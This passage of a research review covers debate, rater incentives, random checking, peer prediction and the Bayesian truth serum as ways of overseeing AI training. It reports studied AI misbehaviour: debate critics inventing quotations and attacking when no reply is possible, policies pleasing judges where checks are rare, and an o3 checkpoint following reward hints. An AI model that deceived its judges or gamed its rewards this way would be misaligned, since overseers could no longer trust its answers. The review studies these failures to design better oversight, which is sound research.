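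When the judge could not reason before voting, Bob invented quotations and errors, and the judge often believed them. Giving Alice a reply to Bob restored most of the lost accuracy, although she used it partly to argue back in capital letters. Kenton and colleagues also describe a parallel experiment with a smaller Qwen model, in which the critic learned to condemn both right and wrong solutions. In the longer version of that debate, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when nobody could reply. The judge rejected more and more right answers, but the solutions still became more accurate. This is possible because a right answer can still score above average when harsh criticism lowers every score.

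An honest critic alone would not have solved the problem, because Bob could tell whether Alice's solutions were correct but had trouble convincing this judge. Bob learned to classify the solutions well when the DeepMind researchers rewarded correct classification, but progress was slow when they rewarded Bob for bringing the judge to the correct verdict.

Results differ on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training with best-of-N selection, with a weaker judge scoring solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6. On programming problems, this selection made the solutions less accurate when the judge worked alone and more accurate when a critic took part. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference. In preliminary runs at DeepMind, however, a critic that stayed fixed while Alice trained did no better than no critic. One possible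 reason for the difference is that training can teach a habit that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge, and a fixed critic may fail to expose it. Selection cannot teach such a habit because it works on one question at a time.

Careful theory does not guarantee good training either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models with the prover–estimator protocol on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they matched the rewards closely to the theory's assumptions.

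### Overconfident debaters

Exactly one side wins a debate, so two well-calibrated debaters' estimates of their own chances of winning should average 50%. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), the models' estimates averaged about 73%, and the models were poor at revising their confidence as a debate went on. In an older study, student debaters were also overconfident, averaging about 65%, but their estimates varied much more from person to person.

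A judge should therefore ignore a debater's stated confidence. Overconfidence is a more serious problem for protocols that require debaters to state probabilities, such as prover–estimator debate, because an overconfident estimator offers the prover bets that are easy to win. Training on those bets would penalise such errors, so overconfidence in an untrained model doesn't rule out the protocol. Nor does it show that models are bad at persuading judges, because a model can choose effective arguments without accurately forecasting the result.

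The judge's confidence is a more useful sign of whether a verdict is right. In Carro and colleagues' experiments with people, 61.3% of verdicts after a debate were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A developer could train on only the confident verdicts, but would then discard the rest and learn least about the hardest questions. In Rahman and colleagues' study, people were less overconfident after debates than after consultancy, but they were still overconfident, particularly when they said they were more than 80% sure.

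### Weak debaters and known answers

Developers would most want to use debate on questions without known answers, but researchers have hardly tested it on them. The COVID-19 claims, detective stories, programming problems and mathematics all have established answers, so researchers can measure the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to separate sound arguments from persuasive ones when a question has no fixed answer.

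The evidence that optimising debaters for persuasion makes human judges more accurate comes from experiments with models from 2024 or earlier, which debated stories the judges could not read. In studies where people judged newer models, the debaters had not been specially trained to win. The reinforcement-learning experiments used language models as judges and questions with checkable answers. None of these studies had people judge debaters trained by reinforcement learning.

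The tests of whether debaters adapt to a particular judge have also used only older models, such as GPT-4o and o3, that read a description of the judge in a prompt. A debater trained for thousands of rounds against one judge could learn that judge's weaknesses in far more detail. The DeepMind critic, for example, learned to write long-winded critiques, which the researchers could recognise as a trick because they had the answers.

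## Choosing what a judge discloses, checks and rewards

Debate gives the judge a second AI system to listen to. A developer can also keep the same judge and choose what to tell raters and policies in advance, how often to check an answer against the truth, and what to reward when nobody knows the truth. A short calculation can guide each decision if its assumptions fit the case.

### Evidence in the rating guidelines

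Suppose a developer pays raters to estimate how many hours a programming task will take, and part of their pay depends on agreeing with one another. The developer has a rough estimate from similar tasks and could add it to the guidelines, which would make it a shared signal with precision α. Each rater also reads the code, which provides a private signal with precision β.

In the Morris–Shin equilibrium, such raters rely on the shared signal more than its quality justifies. The expected squared error of one rater's number is

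(α + β(1 − r)²) / (α + β(1 − r))²

This equals the squared weight on each signal times the variance of that signal's error, summed over the two signals. The table uses β = 1 and compares raters with an agreement weight of 0.8 to raters who gain only from accuracy.

| Precision of the estimate in the guidelines (α) | Error with r = 0.8 | Error with r = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No estimate | 1.00 | 1.00 |
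| 0.12 | 1.56 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Raters rewarded only for accuracy do better with any shared estimate, however rough. When agreement has a weight of 0.8, a rough estimate is worse than none until its precision reaches 0.6 times that of each rater's private information. Morris and Shin show that a small improvement in the shared estimate increases the error whenever α is below (2r − 1)(1 − r)β, where α is the precision of the shared estimate, β is the precision of each rater's private information, and r is the weight on agreement. This can happen only if r is above one half, so a developer can also solve the problem by cutting the bonus for agreement until r is one half or less.

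Central bankers took an interest in this result because it seemed to imply that they should say less. Svensson (2006), in *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con*, objects that the harmful cases are rare. The expression (2r − 1)(1 − r) is at most 1/8, at r = 0.75, so more precision can do harm only if the shared signal is less than an eighth as precise as one person's private evidence. Central banks spend far more on forecasting than any private trader does, and Svensson cites research in which the Federal Reserve's forecasts were more accurate than private ones. Svensson adds that some shared information always exists. If it already puts people at or beyond the peak of the error, any further improvement helps.

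Morris, Shin and Hui Tong (2006) accepted these conclusions in their reply but pointed out that the shared signal must have a precision of at least (2r − 1)β to be better than none. At r = 0.95, that is 90% of the precision of private evidence.

Svensson's reassurance applies better to guidelines written for a single question than to general ones. An author who has spent a week on one question probably knows more about it than a rater with ten minutes. But developers write one set of guidelines for many thousands of questions, and a general tip, such as that thorough answers tend to be longer, is very weak evidence about any particular answer and could easily fall below the one-eighth line.

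The reply also considers private signals that share an error, as they would if everyone had absorbed the same flawed conventional wisdom. In its example, two players with r = 0.5 each have a private signal that contains half of a common error. The authority has two sources of equal quality, one containing the whole common error and one independent of it. It can publish the average of both, which has an error variance of 0.5, or only the independent source, which has a variance of 1. The players' expected squared error is lower with the independent source (0.35) than with the average (0.39), even though the average is more precise, because the independent source doesn't repeat an error that the players already make.

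Svensson thinks it is more sensible to assume that the authority's flawed source contains only half of the common error, as the players' own signals do. Under that assumption, publishing the combined estimate reduces the players' error to 0.20. So anyone writing guidelines for raters has to ask how much of the content comes from sources the raters have already read.

### When a developer averages the raters

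Svensson's argument concerns the error of each person's own choice. A developer who averages the numbers of n raters cares about the error of the average, in which private errors shrink and the shared one does not. If the private errors are independent, the error of the average is

(α + β(1 − r)² / n) / (α + β(1 − r))²

This error is smaller than 1/(nβ), the error without a guide, only when the guide's precision exceeds β(n − 2 + 2r). With one rater, this threshold is the earlier (2r − 1)β. With ten raters and r = 0.8, it is 9.6β, so the guide's estimate must be almost as precise as that of all ten raters together.

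Most of this harm does not come from the bonus for agreement. With r = 0 the threshold is still 8β, because each of the ten raters sensibly uses the same estimate, and the average then counts its error ten times. Raters who share misconceptions are equivalent to fewer than ten independent raters, which lowers the threshold.

The developer can avoid the loss by keeping the estimate out of the guidelines and combining it with the raters' average afterwards, weighting each by its precision. With α = β = 1 and ten raters, the error is then 1/11, or 0.09, compared with 0.70 if the raters see the estimate first. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, find that Morris and Shin's case against disclosure is considerably stronger when a central bank can act directly on what it knows as well as announce it.

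The calculation applies to the parts of a guide that give raters evidence about the answer, and is not a reason to withhold definitions. Raters who don't know whether "hours" includes testing will estimate different quantities, which violates the model's assumption that they are all estimating the same θ.

### Telling developers what a test covers

People who design tests for finished AI systems face a similar decision. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, model an evaluator who wants systems to be good at everything people use them for but can test only part of it. The developer never sees the test questions in advance, but knowing which skills the test covers is enough to make it neglect the rest.

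Suppose four skills matter equally, and the developer's budget limits the squares of the skill levels to a total of 1. If the developer knows that the test covers two of the skills, it raises both to 0.71 and leaves the others at zero, for an average of 0.35 across all four. If it expects the evaluator to pick one of the four at random, it raises each to 0.5, and the average is 0.5. The evaluator doesn't need a test for the other two skills, as long as the developer thinks it might have one.

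Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published test can guarantee the best outcome when it omits some relevant tasks. If the evaluator instead draws a task at random from a secret set, the developer trains for whatever it believes the set might contain. The evaluator's loss is then at most 4B times the distance between that belief and the tasks' real importance. B is the largest possible range of scores on a task, and the distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the developer's belief is 5% off, the evaluator loses at most a fifth of that range. If it is 25% off, the bound equals the full range and no longer limits the loss.

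Secrecy becomes less effective over time because the developer learns something about the set from every published result. If the developer starts with accurate beliefs about which tasks matter, the bound after m of F possible tasks have been revealed is 4B · m/(m + F). With 400 possible tasks and eight revealed per round, the bound guarantees nothing after 17 rounds. Revealing one task per round keeps the bound useful for 133 rounds, but a score based on a single task is very noisy.

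The evaluator can restore the incentive by finding gaps in its coverage, for example from users' complaints, and adding tasks to fill them. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds using the results of 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions. The loss kept growing without new tasks, but peaked and then fell when the evaluator added them. The loss was worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely updated the set, as Truong and colleagues note many benchmarks do.

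The theory depends on what developers believe, which is hard to measure. A developer who is sure that the secret test resembles last year's will train for last year's. Secret tests are also harder for outsiders to audit, and new tasks take time to add. HELM, a well-known benchmark collection, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds a year.

These results are about a company's decisions between rounds of testing. A policy in training learns much faster because it receives a reward for every answer, and thousands of training steps soon reveal which skills the reward covers. Secrecy therefore protects a test kept out of training much better than it protects the reward itself. The argument for secrecy doesn't conflict with Heckett and Conitzer's announced rules for debates, which favour the side with more genuine evidence, because secrecy addresses a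 different problem, which is that a developer can meet a published test honestly and still neglect everything else.

### Checking answers at random

Checking every answer against the truth may cost too much, but a developer may be able to check some. Suppose that an unchecked answer that pleases the judge earns g more than the true answer. With probability p, the developer looks up the truth and replaces the judge's verdict, and a false answer then earns D less than the true one. A policy that knows the truth earns more on average by telling it when

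p · D > (1 − p) · g

For the Pennsylvania question, g = 1 if the judge firmly believes the answer is Philadelphia. If a check scores right answers 1 and wrong ones 0, then D = 1 and the developer has to check more than half of the answers. If the judge is instead one rater drawn at random from a pool in which two thirds accept "Philadelphia", g is 1/3 and the break-even point is checking a quarter of the answers.

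With a larger penalty, the judge can check less often. The penalty must be larger if the policy is uncertain, because the policy might be punished for answering honestly. Let c be the probability the policy gives to Harrisburg, with the rest on Philadelphia. The left-hand side of the condition then becomes p(2c − 1)D. The table shows the penalty at which honest and dishonest answers earn the same expected reward when g = 1.

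| Share of answers checked | Policy certain of the truth | Policy 80% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 4 | 6.7 |
| 10% | 9 | 15 |
| 5% | 19 | 32 |
| 1% | 99 | 165 |

A large penalty can stop a policy from giving the false answer without leading it to give the true one. Under Yue and Vance's rule, "I don't know" earns 0.5. Suppose the developer checks 10% of answers, with a penalty of 15. The true answer, "Harrisburg", earns 1 when checked and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.1. The false answer, "Philadelphia", earns 0.9 from the judge and loses 1.4 in the checks, for an average of −0.5, so the policy does best by abstaining. To get a policy that knows the true answer to give it, the developer would have to lower the reward for abstaining below 0.1, but then a policy that doesn't know the answer would guess.

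The training method can also cancel the effect of a larger penalty. Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which draws a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half of a group says "Philadelphia" and half says "Harrisburg". Without a check, the Philadelphia answers get a value of +1 and the Harrisburg answers get −1. If the developer checks the question, these values swap, whether the penalty is 2 or 200. Training then favors the honest answer only if the developer checks more than half of the questions, whatever the penalty.

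Checking single answers instead of whole groups doesn't avoid this, because an answer in a group of eight can't get a value below −√7 (about −2.6). A developer who relies on rare checks with heavy penalties should leave out the division.

### Why the odds may not deter a policy

The condition also has to hold for every kind of question that the policy can recognise. Suppose a fifth of the questions are about capitals, and a developer checks half of the answers to those and none of the others. The developer checks 10% of all answers, but the policy can still learn to be truthful about capitals and agreeable about everything else. Developers are likely to check this unevenly by accident, since they will check whatever is easy to look up.

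A policy that reasons about its judge acts on its own estimate of how often answers are checked. Suppose the developer checks 15% of answers with a penalty of 9, which is enough to make honesty the better choice. If the policy estimates the share at 5%, its expected penalty for pleasing the judge is 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, which is less than the expected gain of 0.95, so it pleases the judge. Announcing the true share may not correct this estimate, since the late o3 checkpoint sometimes followed a hint about its reward even when a notice made a check almost certain.

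Experience corrects the belief slowly when checks are rare. If the developer checks 1% of answers, there is a 37% chance that none of the first hundred is checked, and until a check happens, training reinforces only the pleasing answer. After deployment, there may be no checks to learn from.

Gao and colleagues' payment rule for graders, which pays a flat amount for unchecked work, corresponds to setting g to zero. Honesty then earns more reward than dishonesty if any positive share of answers is checked. But unchecked answers no longer provide any training signal, so in practice the developer trains the policy only on the checked ones.

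### Peer prediction and the cheap cue

Random checks work only when somebody can look up the truth. When nobody can, a developer can use peer prediction. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposes paying a rater according to how well their report predicts another rater's report.

Suppose that half of all programs are correct, and that each rater independently judges a program correctly 80% of the time. If one rater thinks a program is correct, another will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Each rater's report therefore implies a probability for what the other will report. The developer pays the rater 2 plus the natural logarithm of the probability implied for the other's actual report, which is 2 + ln 0.68 = 1.61 if the two reports match and 2 + ln 0.32 = 0.86 if they don't. If one rater is honest, the other earns 1.37 on average for an honest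 report and 1.10 for a false one, and so does best to be honest too.

Raters can earn even more without reading the program. If both call every long program correct and every short one faulty, their reports always match and each earns 1.61. Neither gains by being the only one to switch to honest reporting. Gao and colleagues described this problem with essay length as the cue. In AI training, the cue might be a confident tone or a familiar layout.

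The developer also needs to know the 0.68 figure in advance, which requires knowing how often programs are correct and how reliable the raters are. Later methods remove this need by asking each person for a second number.

### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes McCoy's method. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer, and the method picks the answer that is more popular than predicted. Suppose two thirds of a group say Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect 80% to agree. The other third say it isn't, but know the mistake is common and expect 75% to make it. The average prediction for "no" is then (2/3) × 20% + (1/3) × 25% = 21.7%. In fact 33.3% say no, so the method picks "no", which is correct.

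In the experiments, this method made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, according to MIT News. It also works on a single question, without a record of who was right in the past.

The method fails if the people who know the truth don't realise how few they are. If the third who know about Harrisburg think it is common knowledge and predict 90% for "no", the average prediction for "no" rises to 43%. Only a third actually answer "no", so "yes" becomes the surprisingly popular answer. The method also cannot help if nobody in the group knows the truth.

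### The Bayesian truth serum

The surprisingly popular rule picks an answer from reports that people have already given. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, uses the same two questions to pay people, so that they have a reason to report honestly. For someone who gives answer k and predicts a share q_j for each answer j, the score is

ln( s_k / m_k ) + Σ_j s_j · ln( q_j / s_j )

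Here s_j is the share of people who gave answer j, and m_j is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The first term rewards giving an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

In the example where the informed third expected 75% to be wrong, the geometric means of the predicted shares are 78.3% for "yes" and 21.5% for "no". People who said "no" score ln(33.3/21.5) = 0.44 for their answer and lose 0.02 for their prediction. People who said "yes" score ln(66.7/78.3) = −0.16 for their answer and lose 0.05 for their prediction.

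The payment works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who thinks the answer is Harrisburg expects that answer to be somewhat more common than the rest of the group will predict, and so expects to score well by giving it. Prelec proved that if everyone in a large group has the same prior beliefs, each person does best by answering honestly when the others do. The designer doesn't need to know those beliefs.

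If everyone follows an easy cue and predicts that everyone will, all scores are zero. When the two terms are weighted equally, the group's scores always add up to zero, so honest people also average zero. If honesty takes effort, the cue is still more attractive. Giving the second term less weight raises an honest group's average slightly above zero, but GRPO removes that gain by subtracting the group's average.

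### Training with the truth serum

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* uses the truth serum as a training reward. For each true-or-false question, the model produces 64 answers, each with a prediction of how many people would say "true", and the truth serum scores them against one another. During training, every question comes with a user's opinion. Before training, SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, changed 23% of its answers on 100 test questions when the user stated a view. After training, it changed 4%, and its accuracy when the user stated a view rose from 80% to 93%. The same training with a reward for correct answers raised this accuracy by 17 percentage points, compared with 13 for the truth serum.

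In four other small models, sycophancy on these questions fell significantly in only one, and with only one of two prompts. The researchers had also used the correct answers to choose which checkpoint to keep, and they trained each configuration only once. Ordinary fine-tuning on labelled examples reduced SmolLM3's changed answers to 1% with about an eightieth of the compute, so the truth serum makes sense only where labels are scarce.

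It is also unclear why the method works. When the researchers rewarded only the first term, the policy ended up giving the same answer to everything. When they rewarded only the prediction term, sycophancy fell almost as much as with the full score, even though that term doesn't depend on the answer. A simpler scheme that gives a larger reward for matching a peer on a rare answer reduced sycophancy significantly, but the robust truth serum, a variant with stronger theoretical guarantees, did not. The researchers suspect that the extra reward for rare answers matters most, but they can't rule out that the robust version failed only because its rewards were noisier.

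This training won't correct a misconception that the policy holds firmly. If all 64 answers say "Philadelphia" and predict full agreement, every score is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. A reward for matching the policy's own majority answer would be worse, since it would reward the mistake. But the truth serum can also reward the mistake if the predictions are inaccurate. Suppose 60 answers say "Philadelphia" and four say "Harrisburg", while all 64 predict a 70/30 split. Each "Philadelphia" answer then scores ln(0.94/0.70) = 0.29, because the mistake is more common than predicted, and each "Harrisburg" answer scores −1.57.

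### Peer prediction with a very small model

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to long written answers. A small language model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is before and after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's reward is the increase in log-probability, so the expert never has to decide which answer is right. The idea is that an honest, informative answer helps the expert predict what others will write, while a misleading one does not.

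To test this as a training reward, they first fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge recovered less. Four copies of one model supplied the answers, and only one was told to deceive, so most answers were honest.

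The method works best when the expert is weak. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert depends more on what it reads, so a misleading answer damages its predictions more. The table shows how the scores of individual answers correlate with whether the answers are right.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
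| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but the change of sign matters because it means that wrong answers scored higher than right ones, on average, with a 7-billion-parameter expert. A developer therefore has to test several experts on questions with known answers before trusting any of them.

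How well the method works depends on the subject as much as on the expert. When Qiu and colleagues averaged scores and accuracy within each field, the correlation between them was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method seems to depend on answers that contain reasoning, because the expert uses that reasoning to make predictions. For a question like "What is the capital of Pennsylvania?", this reward could well make answers less accurate.

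The outcome also depends on how many participants are honest. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, the deceptive participants outscored the honest ones once they made up half the group. A smaller, 0.36-billion-parameter expert did better but gave mixed results when three of the four were deceptive. Copies of a single policy in training are likely to go wrong together, so a developer should include participants from other sources.

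The table lists the rules discussed here and the conditions under which each is likely to help.

| Choice | Conditions it needs |
|---|---|
| Put evidence about the answers in the guidelines | Each rater's number counts separately, and either r is below 0.5 or the evidence is at least (2r − 1) times as precise as a rater's own |
| Withhold that evidence and combine it with the ratings afterwards | The developer averages several raters whose errors are largely independent |
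| Keep a test's contents secret | Developers believe it may cover any skill that matters, and the evaluator keeps adding tasks to fill gaps |
| Check answers at random | p · D exceeds (1 − p) · g for every recognisable kind of question, abstaining earns less than telling the truth, and the training method preserves the size of penalties |
| Choose the surprisingly popular answer | Some people know the truth and realise that most others don't |
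| Reward answers with the Bayesian truth serum | The policy gives varied answers, predicts their frequency fairly well and starts out mostly honest |
| Reward answers that help a small model predict others | Most participants are honest, answers include reasoning, and a labelled sample confirms that right answers score higher |
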